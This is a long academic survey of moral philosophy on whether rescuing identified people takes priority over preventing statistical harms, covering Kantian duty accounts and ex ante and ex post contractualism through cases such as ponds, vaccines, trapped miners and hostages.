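Neither of the opposing readings explains why the pond differs from the fence. A rigorist can tell the walker not to put her suit before the child, but he must also tell her not to buy a new suit when she could pay for the fence. He needs a further argument against the violinist, who is acting on a duty. The latitudinal reading explains why the walker may decline to pay for the fence, but it still has to explain why she must save the child.

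### Why the walker cannot help someone else instead

In her dissertation, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), Violetta Igneski argues that we have a perfect duty to rescue, separate from our imperfect duty to help the needy. The duty to rescue requires a particular act because the situation determines what the rescuer must do and for whom. We can call this feature determinacy, after the title of Igneski's reply to Kamm, *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* (2001).

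Igneski's distinction explains why the walker who helped someone last week must still help now. A rescuer completely fulfills a perfect duty by doing the required act, so last week's rescue fulfilled only last week's duty, just as repaying one friend doesn't cancel a debt to another. By contrast, nobody ever finishes helping the needy, though each person can do her share. Igneski claims that rescue leaves less choice, not that it is always the more pressing duty.

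Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, argues that circumstances can never turn an imperfect duty into a perfect one. On Kant's definition, the difference depends on how a maxim fails the test, and a world in which no one helps is equally conceivable whether the child is near or far. This is right about Kant, but it may not apply to Igneski's account, which distinguishes the two duties by what they require. Hope also notes that philosophers have used the words "perfect" and "imperfect" for at least three different distinctions.

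In *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* (2015), Alice Pinheiro Walla avoids this objection by holding that rescue falls under the ordinary imperfect duty, but that the duty's "latitude shrinks away" in some circumstances. Similarly, a driver can usually choose among several roads home, but has no choice if all except one are flooded. Sticker replies that Pinheiro Walla describes this loss of latitude but still needs to explain why refusing to save a drowning child is incompatible with caring about other people's happiness, while refusing to help with a piano is not.

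One possible explanation is that some refusals show a person was never committed to helping at all. Hope says this of someone who won't call an ambulance for a person who collapses in front of him. But this explanation doesn't fit Stohr's example of a woman driving home on a secluded road, tired and hungry, who has already stopped for three injured motorists when she comes to a fourth. It would be wrong for her to drive on, yet she obviously has some commitment to helping people.

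Sticker looks instead at why Kant thinks there is a duty to help. A person could will a world in which nobody helped anyone move pianos, since she would also be spared moving other people's. But she can't will a world in which nobody would save her from serious distress. Someone who helps move a piano instead of saving a child has therefore misunderstood why she has to help anyone. Sticker replies to the tired driver that she wouldn't accept "I've already helped three people" from a stranger if she were the one in the car. He replies to the violinist that she can practice tomorrow, when it will be too late to save the child.

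Sticker's argument also applies to people far away. A starving person on another continent wouldn't accept the driver's excuse either, and nobody can save him once he has died. Sticker leaves open how much we owe such people, though he allows someone to take a break from charity if constant rescuing would wreck her ability to develop her talents.

### Need and indifference

Barbara Herman offers a different solution in an earlier article, which Stohr examines at length. She distinguishes kindness from a duty of mutual aid, which applies when a person needs help to go on living and acting as a rational being. Changing a stranger's tire is usually a kindness, but it becomes a duty if the stranger is on the way to the hospital. The helper then may not refuse because she helped someone yesterday, and she may refuse because of the burden only if she would have to sacrifice a need as basic as the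 stranger's.

Stohr thinks Herman's duty of mutual aid demands both too much and too little. If a wealthy surgeon with no pressing family obligations volunteers for two weeks in a poor country, it's hard to see how she could ever justify going home on Herman's account, because patients would still need her and she would lose nothing comparable by staying. The duty demands too little of a man standing by the buttons in an elevator, who ought to hold the door for some elderly people even though they could just wait for the next one.

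Stohr proposes that beneficence consists of a wide duty to help others sometimes and a narrow duty never to be indifferent to anyone as a person with aims of her own. There are usually several ways to avoid indifference. Someone who gives generously to a good local program for homeless people can politely refuse to give a homeless man change, because she is already doing something for him. But someone who refuses to give CPR because he has dinner plans cannot sincerely apologize for refusing. When helping is the only way not to be indifferent to someone, one must help. The tired driver therefore has to stop, because what she did for the first three motorists does not show concern for the fourth.

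It also explains why the surgeon may go home. While hundreds of people need operations, no particular patient can reasonably expect her to choose him. If only one patient remains in the waiting room on her last day, she ought to operate and perhaps delay her flight. He has appealed to her directly, and Stohr thinks turning away someone who does this can humiliate him in a way that neglecting unknown people doesn't.

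Hope objects that we inevitably neglect most people in the world, so the duty not to be indifferent to anyone can't be a perfect duty. This objection would be serious if Stohr meant that we must do something for everyone, but her duty concerns attitudes. As Formosa and Sticker point out, we can value everyone's aims even though we can promote only a few of them.

Sticker and Hope both deny that the victim has a right to be rescued. Sticker cites Kant's statement that nobody has "a right to require of me that I sacrifice my ends", provided those ends aren't immoral. Hope imagines three men stranded on separate rocks as the tide rises, and a rescuer who has time to save only two. She doesn't wrong the man she leaves, so Hope concludes that he had no right to her help, and that the other two therefore had none either. But on Anscombe's view, all three might have a right that the rescuer not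 stand idle, which she respects by saving two. Hope's example also doesn't cover a walker who finds one child alone in a pond, and so has no choice of whom to save. The example is therefore weak evidence against Miller, although Kant clearly shared Hope's view.

### The only person who can prevent a harm

If determinacy makes the duty to rescue strict, it should do so at any distance and over any length of time. The radio operator who alone hears a distress call from a yacht two hundred miles away is a fairly easy case. She knows what she has to do and for whom, so on Igneski's account her duty is as strict as if the crew were drowning in front of her. She has no better excuse on the other accounts, because the crew are in distress, their lives depend on her, and they have appealed to her directly. Stohr thinks proximity can make it more reasonable to expect help, but she also counts nearness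 to the means of helping, and the operator is at the radio.

Prevention cases are harder for Kantian accounts. Suppose a visitor crossing the dry bed of a new reservoir, an hour before engineers flood it, sees that the grille over an outlet pipe has come loose. She can fasten it, but the grease will ruin her $1,000 suit. She cannot reach the engineers in time, nobody can get to the grille once the water rises, and no warning will keep swimmers away. A thousand children will swim there, and if the grille stays loose, each will face the same one-in-a-thousand risk as at the unfenced pond. Fastening it would eliminate that risk.

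Unlike someone deciding whether to pay for the fence, the visitor can't leave the job to the town or come back next month. If a perfect duty is one that requires a particular act, then she has a perfect duty to fasten the grille, just as the walker has one to save the child. She doesn't have to choose among the children, because the same act protects all of them. Someone might still object that a rescuer must know whom she is saving, and that the visitor doesn't. But if her duty is less strict only because nobody can identify the victim, then strictness depends on whether the victim can be identified rather than on whether the duty requires a particular act.

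Hill comes close to accepting this result. He describes someone in desperate circumstances who has a single chance to escape a life of brain-numbing labor, and says she may be strictly required to take it, because nothing else would count as seriously trying to develop her talents. Nobody is about to die, and the harm would be spread over decades. Stohr reports that Hill would extend the reasoning to helping others. Bauhn should accept the result too, since he thinks a person's duty is clearest when her help is necessary and sufficient, as the visitor's is.

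Herman's later paper *Thinking About Imperfect Duties* (2014) supports the same conclusion. She argues that the discretion in an imperfect duty is there to serve the duty's purpose, not to benefit the person who has the duty. Giving people some choice about fences may well help children, since different people can then protect different ponds, but it helps no one to leave the visitor free to walk away from the grille.

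Timmermann and Kleingeld would also require her to fasten it, unless another duty prevented it. But they would say the same about the ordinary fence, so on their reading it matters much less that she is the only person who can act.

Sticker's account is harder to apply because it gives distress special weight, and none of the children is in distress yet. However, he counts avoiding distress, as well as being saved from it, among the concerns that give rise to the duty to help. He also uses "distress" for any grave need, immediate or not. A child certain to drown in the pipe in five years would have as much reason as Stohr's fourth motorist to reject the excuse that the visitor had already helped other people. A child with a one-in-a-thousand chance of drowning might find that excuse easier to accept, since people take risks of that size themselves.

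Stohr has the most reason to resist. The children haven't asked the visitor for anything, they will never learn that she was there, and walking away wouldn't humiliate them. But Stohr thinks general indifference is bad too, and in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty* (2023) she attributes rich people's indifference to distant suffering partly to vice. A visitor who cares more about a suit than about a child's life seems to show the indifference Stohr condemns. However, Stohr's account gives the visitor an alternative that the walker doesn't have.

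The alternative resembles the program for homeless people. Suppose that for the same $1,000 the visitor could vaccinate the same thousand children against a disease that would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing each of them. If she keeps her suit clean and pays for the vaccines, she improves every child's chances as much as she would have by fastening the grille, so none of them could accuse her of indifference. The walker at the pond has no such alternative, because no other benefit can make up for letting the child drown. So even the only person able to remove a danger may keep some latitude, as long as the danger to each person is small enough for another kind of help to offset it. If a loose grille meant almost certain death for one particular swimmer, a vaccine would be no substitute, and the visitor would have as little choice as the walker, even if the swimmer wasn't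 due to arrive for ten years.

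## Stronger claims for people who face a high risk

Some philosophers explain the difference between rescue and prevention by how much risk each person bears. On their view, the drowning child has a stronger claim than any child near the unfenced pond only because her risk is higher. They hold that the strength of a person's claim doesn't depend on how far away she is or how soon the harm will come.

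In the simplest case, from the bioethicist Norman Daniels, there are five tablets of a medicine and six people who could use them. Alice will die unless she takes all five. Each of the other five people has a one-in-five chance of dying of the same disease, and a single tablet would remove that risk. Either way the tablets save one life on average, but Daniels thinks we have a stronger obligation to treat Alice, because "concentration of risk matters morally". For anyone who disagrees, he raises the numbers until Alice needs 1,000 tablets that could instead protect 1,000 people from a one-in-a-thousand risk each, the same odds as in the choice between the drowning child and the fence.

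Daniels doesn't seem to favor Alice simply to be sure of saving a life. Someone might favor her for that reason if the five risks are independent, because there is then a 33 percent chance that none of the five would die even without help. But Kelleher, in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (2013), reads Daniels as favoring Alice even when one of the others is certain to die. Kelleher rejects Daniels's conclusion, as do Brock and Wikler. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), Daniels contrasts Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 from strangers, with the children who will fall into wells next year if nobody caps the wells better. He at first thought the preference for a child like Jessica had no moral force, but came to believe that reasonable people can disagree about it.

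Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, interprets Daniels as treating a chance of survival as a good to be shared fairly. On this view, Alice should come first because she has no chance without the tablets, while the others each have an 80 percent chance. But suppose five men will all die unless we act, and we can either save Anthony for certain or save one of the other four, each with an equal chance of being saved. Fair sharing now favors helping the four, because that gives each of them a 25 percent chance instead of saving Anthony for certain. Daniels could accept this, since all five men start out facing the same risk. A more serious objection, which Żuradzki quotes from Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012), is that what people want is to live, and someone who dies is hardly better off for having had good odds.

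### Three vaccines for a million children

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends a similar conclusion without treating chances as goods to share. As an ex ante contractualist, he discounts each person's claim by how unlikely she is to suffer the harm, and he compares claims one at a time.

In Frick's main example, Mass Vaccination, a virus will kill a million children unless we produce a vaccine, and we can make only one of three. The paralyzing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralyzed leg. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, and the children's risks are independent. The selective vaccine cures 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify by their genes. About 1,000 children will die with either the risky or the selective vaccine. Frick nevertheless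 ranks the risky vaccine first, the paralyzing vaccine second, and the selective vaccine last.

He defends the risky vaccine by asking what we should do if only one child were ill. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this argument with a child called Ann, for whom full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0. The paralyzing vaccine gives Ann 8 for certain. The risky vaccine gives her an average of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. If Ann dies, we can say that we did what was best for her as far as anybody could tell, which we could not say to any child after choosing the paralyzing vaccine.

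Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, supports the step from one child to a million. He argues that if it is fine to act in one person's expected interests when we deal with her alone, it is still fine when we deal with each member of a group in the same way. But the argument may prove too much. If Ann has no complaint, it is unclear why anyone should compensate her family, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticizes the ex ante view on this ground.

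The selective vaccine is different because we cannot tell the 1,000 children it does not protect that we acted in their interests. Each of them has a claim against certain death, which is far stronger than any child's claim to keep the use of a leg. As Frick sees it, if we choose the selective vaccine, there are particular children who we know will die, whereas with the risky vaccine we know only that some children will.

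Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seemed to justify appalling rules. Everybody might gain on average from a rule that forced a few randomly chosen people to undergo dangerous medical experiments. Frick answers with a "decomposition test", which requires that we can justify each step to everyone when we take it. Once we had picked the victims, we could not justify the experiments to them. Scanlon has since adopted the ex ante view and credits Frick's work.

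### The trapped miner and his colleagues

Frick also applies his view to a direct choice between rescue and prevention. Jones, a miner, is trapped in a shaft and will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones.

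Rüger begins with a choice between saving Jones from certain death and lowering Bob's risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent. Clearly we should save Jones. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob, and contractualists don't add different people's claims together, so Jones still has the strongest claim. Rüger points out that this gives no priority to identified people as such. The night watchman beside the boiler is as easy to identify as Jones, but his claim is much weaker because his risk is only one in a thousand.

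The verdict also depends on when we ask the miners. Suppose that before the accident all 101 knew that one of them would be trapped, but not which one. Under a rule of rescuing the trapped man, each would have faced about a 3 percent risk of dying, all of it from later accidents. Under a rule of leaving him and making the mine safer, each would have faced about a 2 percent risk, half from being the trapped man and half from later accidents. So all of them, including Jones, had reason to prefer the safety rule. Frick can still appeal to his decomposition test to insist on the rescue, since once Jones was trapped we could not justify to him our abandoning him. But the 100 others could reply that Jones would have chosen the safety rule a week earlier.

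Frick himself thinks the ex ante view goes too far when many people's lives are at stake. If 1,000 other miners would benefit, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, yet on this view Jones would still have the strongest claim. Frick therefore allows a large enough loss of life to override contractualist claims. Rüger objects that this change looks designed to fit a few cases, and that contractualists who reject the ex ante view could make the same change to their own theory. Emma Curran applies these views to the choice between medical treatment and AI safety research, where far more people can be affected.

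### When nobody knows who is doomed

Rüger's main objections concern cases in which someone is certain to die but nobody knows who. In one, we have tested all the children and found that the selective vaccine will not work for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has destroyed the records. Losing the records does not change which children will die if we use this vaccine. But as far as we know, each child now has a 99.9 percent chance of recovery, just as with the risky vaccine. Frick's view therefore implies that we may use the selective vaccine after losing the records, though not before.

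Rüger argues that the records should make no difference. Suppose we have two selective vaccines, each of which will fail to protect a different group of 1,000 unknown children. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick one at random. Before we use it, we recover its records and learn which children it will fail. On the ex ante view, we should now switch, because those children have claims against certain death, while as far as we know the other vaccine leaves each child with at most a tiny risk. But switching would only replace 1,000 deaths with 1,000 others, and the second group would die because we had found records about the first.

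Frick discusses a similar case in which we could identify the doomed children, but only with a very expensive test. He thinks we may use the vaccine without testing, because there are limits to what we must spend on finding out. Żuradzki objects that a cheaper test could then turn a permissible vaccination program into a wrong one, and that much would depend on how eager an official was to learn the facts. Frick can answer the point about officials by requiring them to run any test that is cheap enough, but he has to accept that the price of a test can affect whether the program is permissible.

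Rüger's other case, the Glass Box Villain, involves more familiar claims. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and we must choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box or at the other 25. If we refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass, so a bullet would kill her. The other boxes are made of heavy glass that would stop a bullet but shatter, permanently disfiguring the person inside and reducing the value of their life from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists should tell him to shoot at the 25 boxes, since no one in them has a complaint nearly as strong as Zeta's.

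Suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither we nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. If the villain fires at the weak box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 26 chance of dying, for an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he fires at the other boxes, each has a 1 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed and a 25 in 26 chance of disfigurement, for an expected value of 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Each hostage has a slightly higher expected value if the villain kills the person in the weak box, so on the ex ante view we should let him.

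The right choice depends on the number of hostages. With 20 people in heavy glass the two options are equal, and with 19 we should save the person in the weak box. A utilitarian who added up the injuries would agree, because 20 losses of 0.5 equal one loss of 10. Rüger objects that contractualists wanted to avoid this kind of adding, since nobody's disfigurement gets worse when more people are disfigured. He quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people have toothache, nobody suffers the sum of their pains. Frick can't avoid the problem by appealing to overall loss, because that also favors killing the one.

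Frick can reply that we have not added anyone's claims together. Each hostage considers only her own prospects, and Rüger grants that all 26 would ask us to let the villain fire at the weak box. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve would answer that we should decide as we would with full information. Someone who could see into the boxes would know that one of the 26 was asking for the option that would kill her. That is a good reason to discount what the hostages want, but it is a weaker objection to the risky vaccine if no fact about the children yet determines which of them will die.

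### Judging an act by what people will suffer

Rüger prefers a version of the ex post view, on which it makes no difference whether the records survive or whether the boxes are opaque. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses a prevention case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that shows the view's appeal. A hundred laborers are about to till a field containing an unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them seriously. The only person who can operate the mine detector is weak and will catch pneumonia if she goes out in the bad weather. The pneumonia would be a tenth as bad for her as the injury would be for a laborer.

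Each laborer has a 1 percent risk of a harm ten times as bad as pneumonia. On the ex ante view, each laborer's claim is therefore a tenth as strong as hers, so she may stay in bed. On the ex post view, the laborer who would be injured has a claim ten times as strong as hers, so she must go out. The duty to prevent harm can therefore be as strict as the duty to rescue on the ex post view, at least when somebody is certain to be harmed.

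The ex post view seems to forbid many useful activities, because if we build enough bridges or fly enough planes, somebody will almost surely die. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), Steuwer imagines a vaccine that would spare all 40 million Californians a two-month limp but give each a one-in-four-million chance of dying. An American is more than 22 times as likely to be struck by lightning in her lifetime as to die from this vaccine. But about ten people would die, and for a contractualist a single death outweighs any number of limps. In Mass Vaccination, the same reasoning would require us to leave a million children paralyzed in one leg to avoid about 1,000 deaths.

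Scanlon once answered that people who engage in risky activities need only take reasonable precautions. Others point out that bridges and planes also save lives. Rüger suggests that if Frick may appeal to overall well-being, supporters of the ex post view may too when a million legs are at stake. None of these replies helps much in the case of the limp, because the vaccine saves no lives and about ten people would die even with the best precautions.

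Steuwer also objects that the verdict can depend on which government decides. Suppose polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person a one-in-40-million risk of death. Across the state, the chance that somebody will die is about 63 percent. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 people, it is just over 1 percent. A small enough chance of death might matter less than a lost finger. Each county could then be right to use the chemical while the state would be wrong to use it everywhere, even though every resident would face the same risk for the same benefit.

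These percentages come from the most plausible way to apply the ex post view when deaths are uncertain. Otsuka argues in *Risking Life and Limb* that we should discount a harm by the chance that someone will suffer it, rather than by each particular person's chance. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one child will drown in the unfenced pond, so the strongest claim to the fence is 63 percent as strong as the drowning child's, instead of a thousandth as strong. A possible second victim has a claim 26 percent as strong, and a possible third has one 8 percent as strong. The claims of all possible victims add up to the strength of the drowning child's claim, so whether the fence matters as much as the rescue depends on whether we may add them.

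Rüger reasons similarly about Jones, the trapped miner. There is only a 60 percent chance that the safety work would save at least two people, so he does not think the ex post view clearly requires us to abandon Jones. He doesn't say how high the chance would have to be for the view to clearly require it.

Steuwer argues that this method fails when everyone would die together. Suppose a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. The expected loss is one life, the same as for the pond, but almost certainly nobody will die, so each possible victim has only a tiny claim even on the ex post view. We could add up the 40 million claims, but Steuwer asks why we may not then also add up the annoyance of millions of soccer fans in Scanlon's example, where we can save a man from agonizing electric shocks only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast. Contractualists insist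 that we must save him however many people are watching.

One could reply that even a small risk of death is more serious than annoyance, so we may add up such risks but not the fans' complaints. Steuwer notes that supporters of the ex ante view could say the same. They could then add up the small risks to the children near the pond, and we would have less reason to prefer the ex post view.

### Treating risk as a further complaint

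Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view while avoiding its drawback. He argues that people can object to having faced a risk as well as to any harm they suffer. If someone plays Russian roulette on a man and the gun does not fire, the man can still object to the risk. If it fires, he can object to both the risk and his death, and a contractualist may combine the two complaints because they belong to the same person.

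In Mass Vaccination, every child who receives the paralyzing vaccine can complain about a paralyzed leg and about living under a rule that made paralysis certain. A child who dies after receiving the risky vaccine can complain about dying and about having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Suikkanen argues that this difference in risk may matter enough to make the paralyzed child's combined complaint stronger, so that we should choose the risky vaccine after all.

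That would give risk a very great weight. On Rüger's scale, a paralyzed leg is a harm of 2 to a child and death is a harm of 10. If complaints follow this scale, the complaint about the risk of paralysis must have a weight of more than 8, over four times that of the paralysis itself. It is hard to see why facing a harm should be so much worse than suffering it. Suikkanen doesn't specify the weight, and says that some version of his view will fit the right verdicts, whatever they are. This makes the view hard to refute, but it also leaves the view unable to help us find those verdicts.

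Suikkanen's more promising suggestion about the trapped miner is that people assure one another, often without saying so, that they will help in an emergency. A miner whom others leave to die can complain that they broke this assurance, whereas a colleague who dies in a later accident cannot. Suikkanen thinks this complaint is enough to justify the rescue when 100 other miners would benefit from the safety work. He thinks it is not enough when a million would benefit, because a rule that always put such rescues first would expose everyone to a serious risk.

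This explains the priority of rescue by what people have led one another to expect, and those expectations can change. A company might have assured its miners that it would keep the mine safe. If a miner then died because the company spent the money elsewhere, that miner too could complain of a broken assurance. The explanation also fits poorly with rescuing a stranger from a pond, unless everyone has given everyone else such an assurance.

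### Luckless victims and doomed victims

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but rejects Frick's emphasis on what we know. He focuses instead on whether a particular person is already certain to be harmed, even if nobody can tell who it is. He illustrates this with variations on a case of Otsuka's in which the government can stop a deadly germ only by releasing a hazard over either Florida or California. If it chooses Florida, a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg, and if it chooses California, exactly one of 40 million people will die.

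In one version, the hazard is a dust that will kill the only Californian with a particular genetic predisposition. Steuwer thinks that this person, whoever it is, has a claim against certain death, so Bob must lose his leg. In another version, a roulette wheel picks the victim, and nothing settles the result before it spins, so every Californian has a one-in-40-million risk of death. Here Steuwer thinks the government may spare Bob's leg. He calls the first victim "doomed" and the second "luckless".

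His defense starts from what contractualists mean by justifying an act to each person. They require that the act be justifiable to that person, whether or not anyone has heard the justification, so it shouldn't matter whether we know the victim's name. A president could address a speech to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", and the words would already apply to one particular person, whereas a speech to whomever the wheel will kill would not yet apply to anyone in particular.

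The table compares the views by the strongest complaint that any child has about each vaccine in Mass Vaccination. Complaints are measured as losses from full health on Rüger's scale, and each view recommends the vaccine with the lowest number. The numbers assume that chance alone determines which children the risky vaccine fails.

| Vaccine | Frick's ex ante view | Steuwer's ex ante view | Ex post view |
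|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Selective, with the victims identified | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Selective, with the records lost | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |

Steuwer avoids both of Rüger's objections, because the children in the lost records and the hostage in the weak box are already doomed. But he also has to distinguish between acts of prevention that look alike. It is not yet determined which child will drown in the unfenced pond, so each child has only a weak claim to the fence. If the pond instead contained a poison that would kill the one local child with a rare gene, that child would have as strong a claim as someone already drowning, even if the poison took years to work.

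Żuradzki describes experiments by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in which people were more willing to help a recipient the researchers had already picked than one they would pick later. The participants knew they would never learn anything meaningful about the recipient, so Frick's view gives no obvious reason for the difference. Żuradzki doubts that the timing of the choice matters morally.

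Steuwer supports his distinction with a wartime story that Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. At an Allied air base in the Pacific, only one crew in four survived its missions. The commanders could have saved more lives by loading half the planes with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, but they refused. Steuwer thinks keeping secret which planes lacked fuel would be no better, since half the pilots would still be doomed. Yet a pilot who did not know which plane he had might reasonably prefer a one-in-two chance of survival to one in four.

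Another difficulty is that the laws of physics may settle everything in advance, in which case every future victim is already doomed. Steuwer replies that events can still be open at the level at which people make decisions. Someone can choose to toss a coin, but not to toss it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, so for moral purposes the result is a matter of chance. It is less clear why a gene that nobody can detect should count as settling the outcome when the exact force of a toss does not.

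Many people will also think that Steuwer gives too little weight to large numbers. He thinks the government may save Bob's leg even if the wheel would kill ten Californians instead of one. He argues that the opposite view is hard to reconcile with other common beliefs. Most people would accept about ten deaths to spare all of California a two-month limp, and contractualists think that saving one man's leg matters more than preventing any number of limps. Anyone who also puts ten lives before Bob's leg ranks the lives above the leg, the leg above the limps, and the limps above the lives, which is inconsistent. Steuwer avoids this by denying that the ten lives come before the leg, though he allows that a large enough number of deaths could override Bob's claim.

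Steuwer's view doesn't always favor people who face certain death. In a case he adapts from Hare, a rescuer can go north and save one person for certain, or go south, where a coin toss will determine which of two people she saves. Steuwer thinks she should go south. In his view, a claim against a 50 percent risk of death is close enough to a claim against certain death for the two southerners' claims to count together. Going south also spreads the chances of being saved more evenly.

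### Whether anyone is wronged when the victims are merely statistical

When someone ignores a distress call, she wrongs the person who sent it. Hare asks what happens to such obligations when the people at risk are merely statistical. As Żuradzki explains, a person is statistical in this strict sense when there is no fact about who she is, however much we learn. For example, after a country vaccinates everyone, there may be no particular people who would have died without the vaccine.

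Hare thinks this gives us a reason to favor identified people. Suppose that Alice and one of four other women will die unless we act, and we can protect either Alice or the four. Saving Alice does something very good for one person. Protecting the four raises each woman's chance of survival from 75 to 100 percent, which is quite good for each of them. But if there is no fact about which of the four would have died, we cannot point to anyone for whom protecting them did something very good. Hare holds that, other things being equal, we should concentrate benefits on one person and spread harms among several, and so we should save Alice.

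This is hard to reconcile with Hare's doubts about whether a chance of survival is a benefit in itself. If what matters is living, three of the four women gain nothing from our protection, and it seems odd to call this a moderate benefit for each of them. There is also an asymmetry between acting and failing to act. If a town builds the pond fence, we may be unable to identify any child whose life it saved, but if the town does not build it and a child drowns, we know that the fence would have saved her.

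Steuwer uses the same indeterminacy against the ex post view. If the government takes Bob's leg to avoid spinning the wheel, he will not have lost it for the sake of any particular person. Otsuka denies that this weakens the case for preventing the greater harm, since somebody would have died. Steuwer's point fits contractualism better, because contractualists want to justify their acts to particular people. But if the wheel does spin, a particular victim or her family can ask why the government put Bob's leg before her life. Steuwer would answer that it would have been wrong for her to take Bob's leg to protect herself from a one-in-40-million risk, so she can't complain that the government declined to take it for her.

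## The case that preventing a death counts as much as a rescue

A consequentialist can argue against giving priority to rescue by pointing out that a child who drowns next summer because nobody fenced the pond loses as much as a child who drowns today. If the fence and the rescue each save one life, they are equally worth doing, and if the fence saves two, it is the better choice. Deontologists usually distrust this kind of counting, but several of them reach nearly the same conclusion about prevention while still denying that we may let someone die to cure any number of headaches. Many of their arguments come from public health, where officials have to choose between treating the sick and protecting the healthy.

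### How tiny risks cause many deaths

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that people whose own risk is fairly low often account for most of the deaths from a danger such as high cholesterol. Kelleher explains this with a bell curve. Few people are at the dangerous end and many are in the middle, where a lot of them die even though each person's risk is low. A measure that slightly lowers everyone's risk can therefore prevent many deaths, even if it does little for those at highest risk. Seatbelt laws, cleaner air and statins, which lower cholesterol, can all work this way.

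Suppose each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of catching a disease and dying of it. A measure that halves this risk lowers each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 10 million, but it prevents 30 deaths on average. An American runs a risk of that size on an average car trip, and might well do so to buy a cupcake. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure can save many lives in a population while offering very little to each person in it.

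The paradox also suggests an argument for rescue. If people sensibly accept such a risk for a cupcake, they could surely accept it to save someone who is dying now. The bioethicist Tony Hope considers this the strongest reason for spending more on identified patients, but he thinks public policy should not follow it.

### A rescue party of 100,000

Hope imagines a trapped miner whom rescue parties of different sizes could save. The larger the party, the safer each rescuer is. Multiplying each rescuer's risk by the size of the party gives the average number of rescuers who would die.

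| Rescuers | Risk of death for each | Average deaths among rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Anyone who has decided to join the rescue party will want it to be as large as possible. But if 100,000 people go, about ten of them will die to save one man. Hope thinks a health service makes the same mistake when it pays for one patient's kidney dialysis with money that would have saved more lives if spent on statins. In effect, it makes everyone who goes without statins join the rescue party.

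Hope's figures are a problem for the ex ante view, though not for rescue in general, since a party of 100 loses a tenth of a life on average and saves one. Suppose an officer can order any number of people to go. Increasing the party from 100 to 100,000 lowers each original rescuer's risk by 9 in 10,000 and raises each newcomer's by only 1 in 10,000. If we compare claims one at a time, the original rescuers have the strongest claims, so the officer should send the larger party and lose about ten people instead of probably none. Frick could avoid this result only through his exception for large losses of life.

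Kelleher calls Hope's argument ingenious but raises three objections. One is that the rescuers take on a new risk when they enter the mine, whereas people who go without statins keep a risk they already had. Many deontologists think endangering people is worse than failing to protect them. Some of our unease about the huge rescue party may therefore come from the thought of sending people to their deaths, which a health service that pays for dialysis doesn't do. Even so, one may object to saving one person when the same money would save ten.

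Kelleher also objects that Hope treats the badness of death as the only reason to save anyone. His example is the film *Saving Private Ryan*, in which a general sends soldiers to bring a man home from the war so that his mother will not lose a fourth son. If mothers have a strong claim against their government not to face that risk, the mission might be right even if it costs more lives than it saves. Kelleher uses the general's order, without defending it, to show that Hope's conclusion depends on whether a dying patient has a similarly strong claim.

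The third objection is that Hope stipulates that about ten rescuers will die, whereas people who go without statins can often lower their risk through diet and exercise. Kelleher imagines a vaccine that protects unbelted motorists as well as a seatbelt would. Hardly anyone would pay for it ahead of a cure for a fatal genetic disease, because motorists can already protect themselves by wearing a seatbelt, which is only mildly annoying.

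Kelleher ultimately thinks this is a weak reason to favor treatment. Many patients are ill now because they did not reduce a small risk years ago, so the argument counts against them too. The prevention paradox also explains why people do not protect themselves. The effort is hardly worthwhile for any one of them, so without outside encouragement or pressure, many of the deaths will occur. He also worries that officials would be quick to blame people for their own illnesses.

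### Whether a future patient is as badly off as a present one

Daniels favors Alice, who will die without the tablets, over people who each face a small risk. This preference is harder to answer. Kelleher tests it by changing the numbers, so that we can either cure Alice or protect a million people who each have a 5-in-a-million chance of dying, which would save five lives. Daniels suggests that Alice's greater risk might matter only as a tie-breaker, in which case we should protect the million. But if her claim wins when we compare it with each other person's claim separately, it should still win here. Kelleher complains that Daniels gives no theoretical reason to stop comparing claims this way once more lives are at stake.

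Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler offer such a reason by denying that Alice has the strongest claim. They compare a patient who has AIDS with a large population whose members each have a slight risk of HIV infection. The patient arouses more compassion, but without prevention many other people will develop AIDS, and each of them is "just as real as the current patient". Similarly, Alice is worse off than the people at risk are now, but no worse off than one of them will be. If one of them will die, there are two equal claims, and Brock and Wikler could decide between them by tossing a coin. If five of the million will die, there are five such claims against Alice's, so a deontologist can put prevention first without adding weak claims together.

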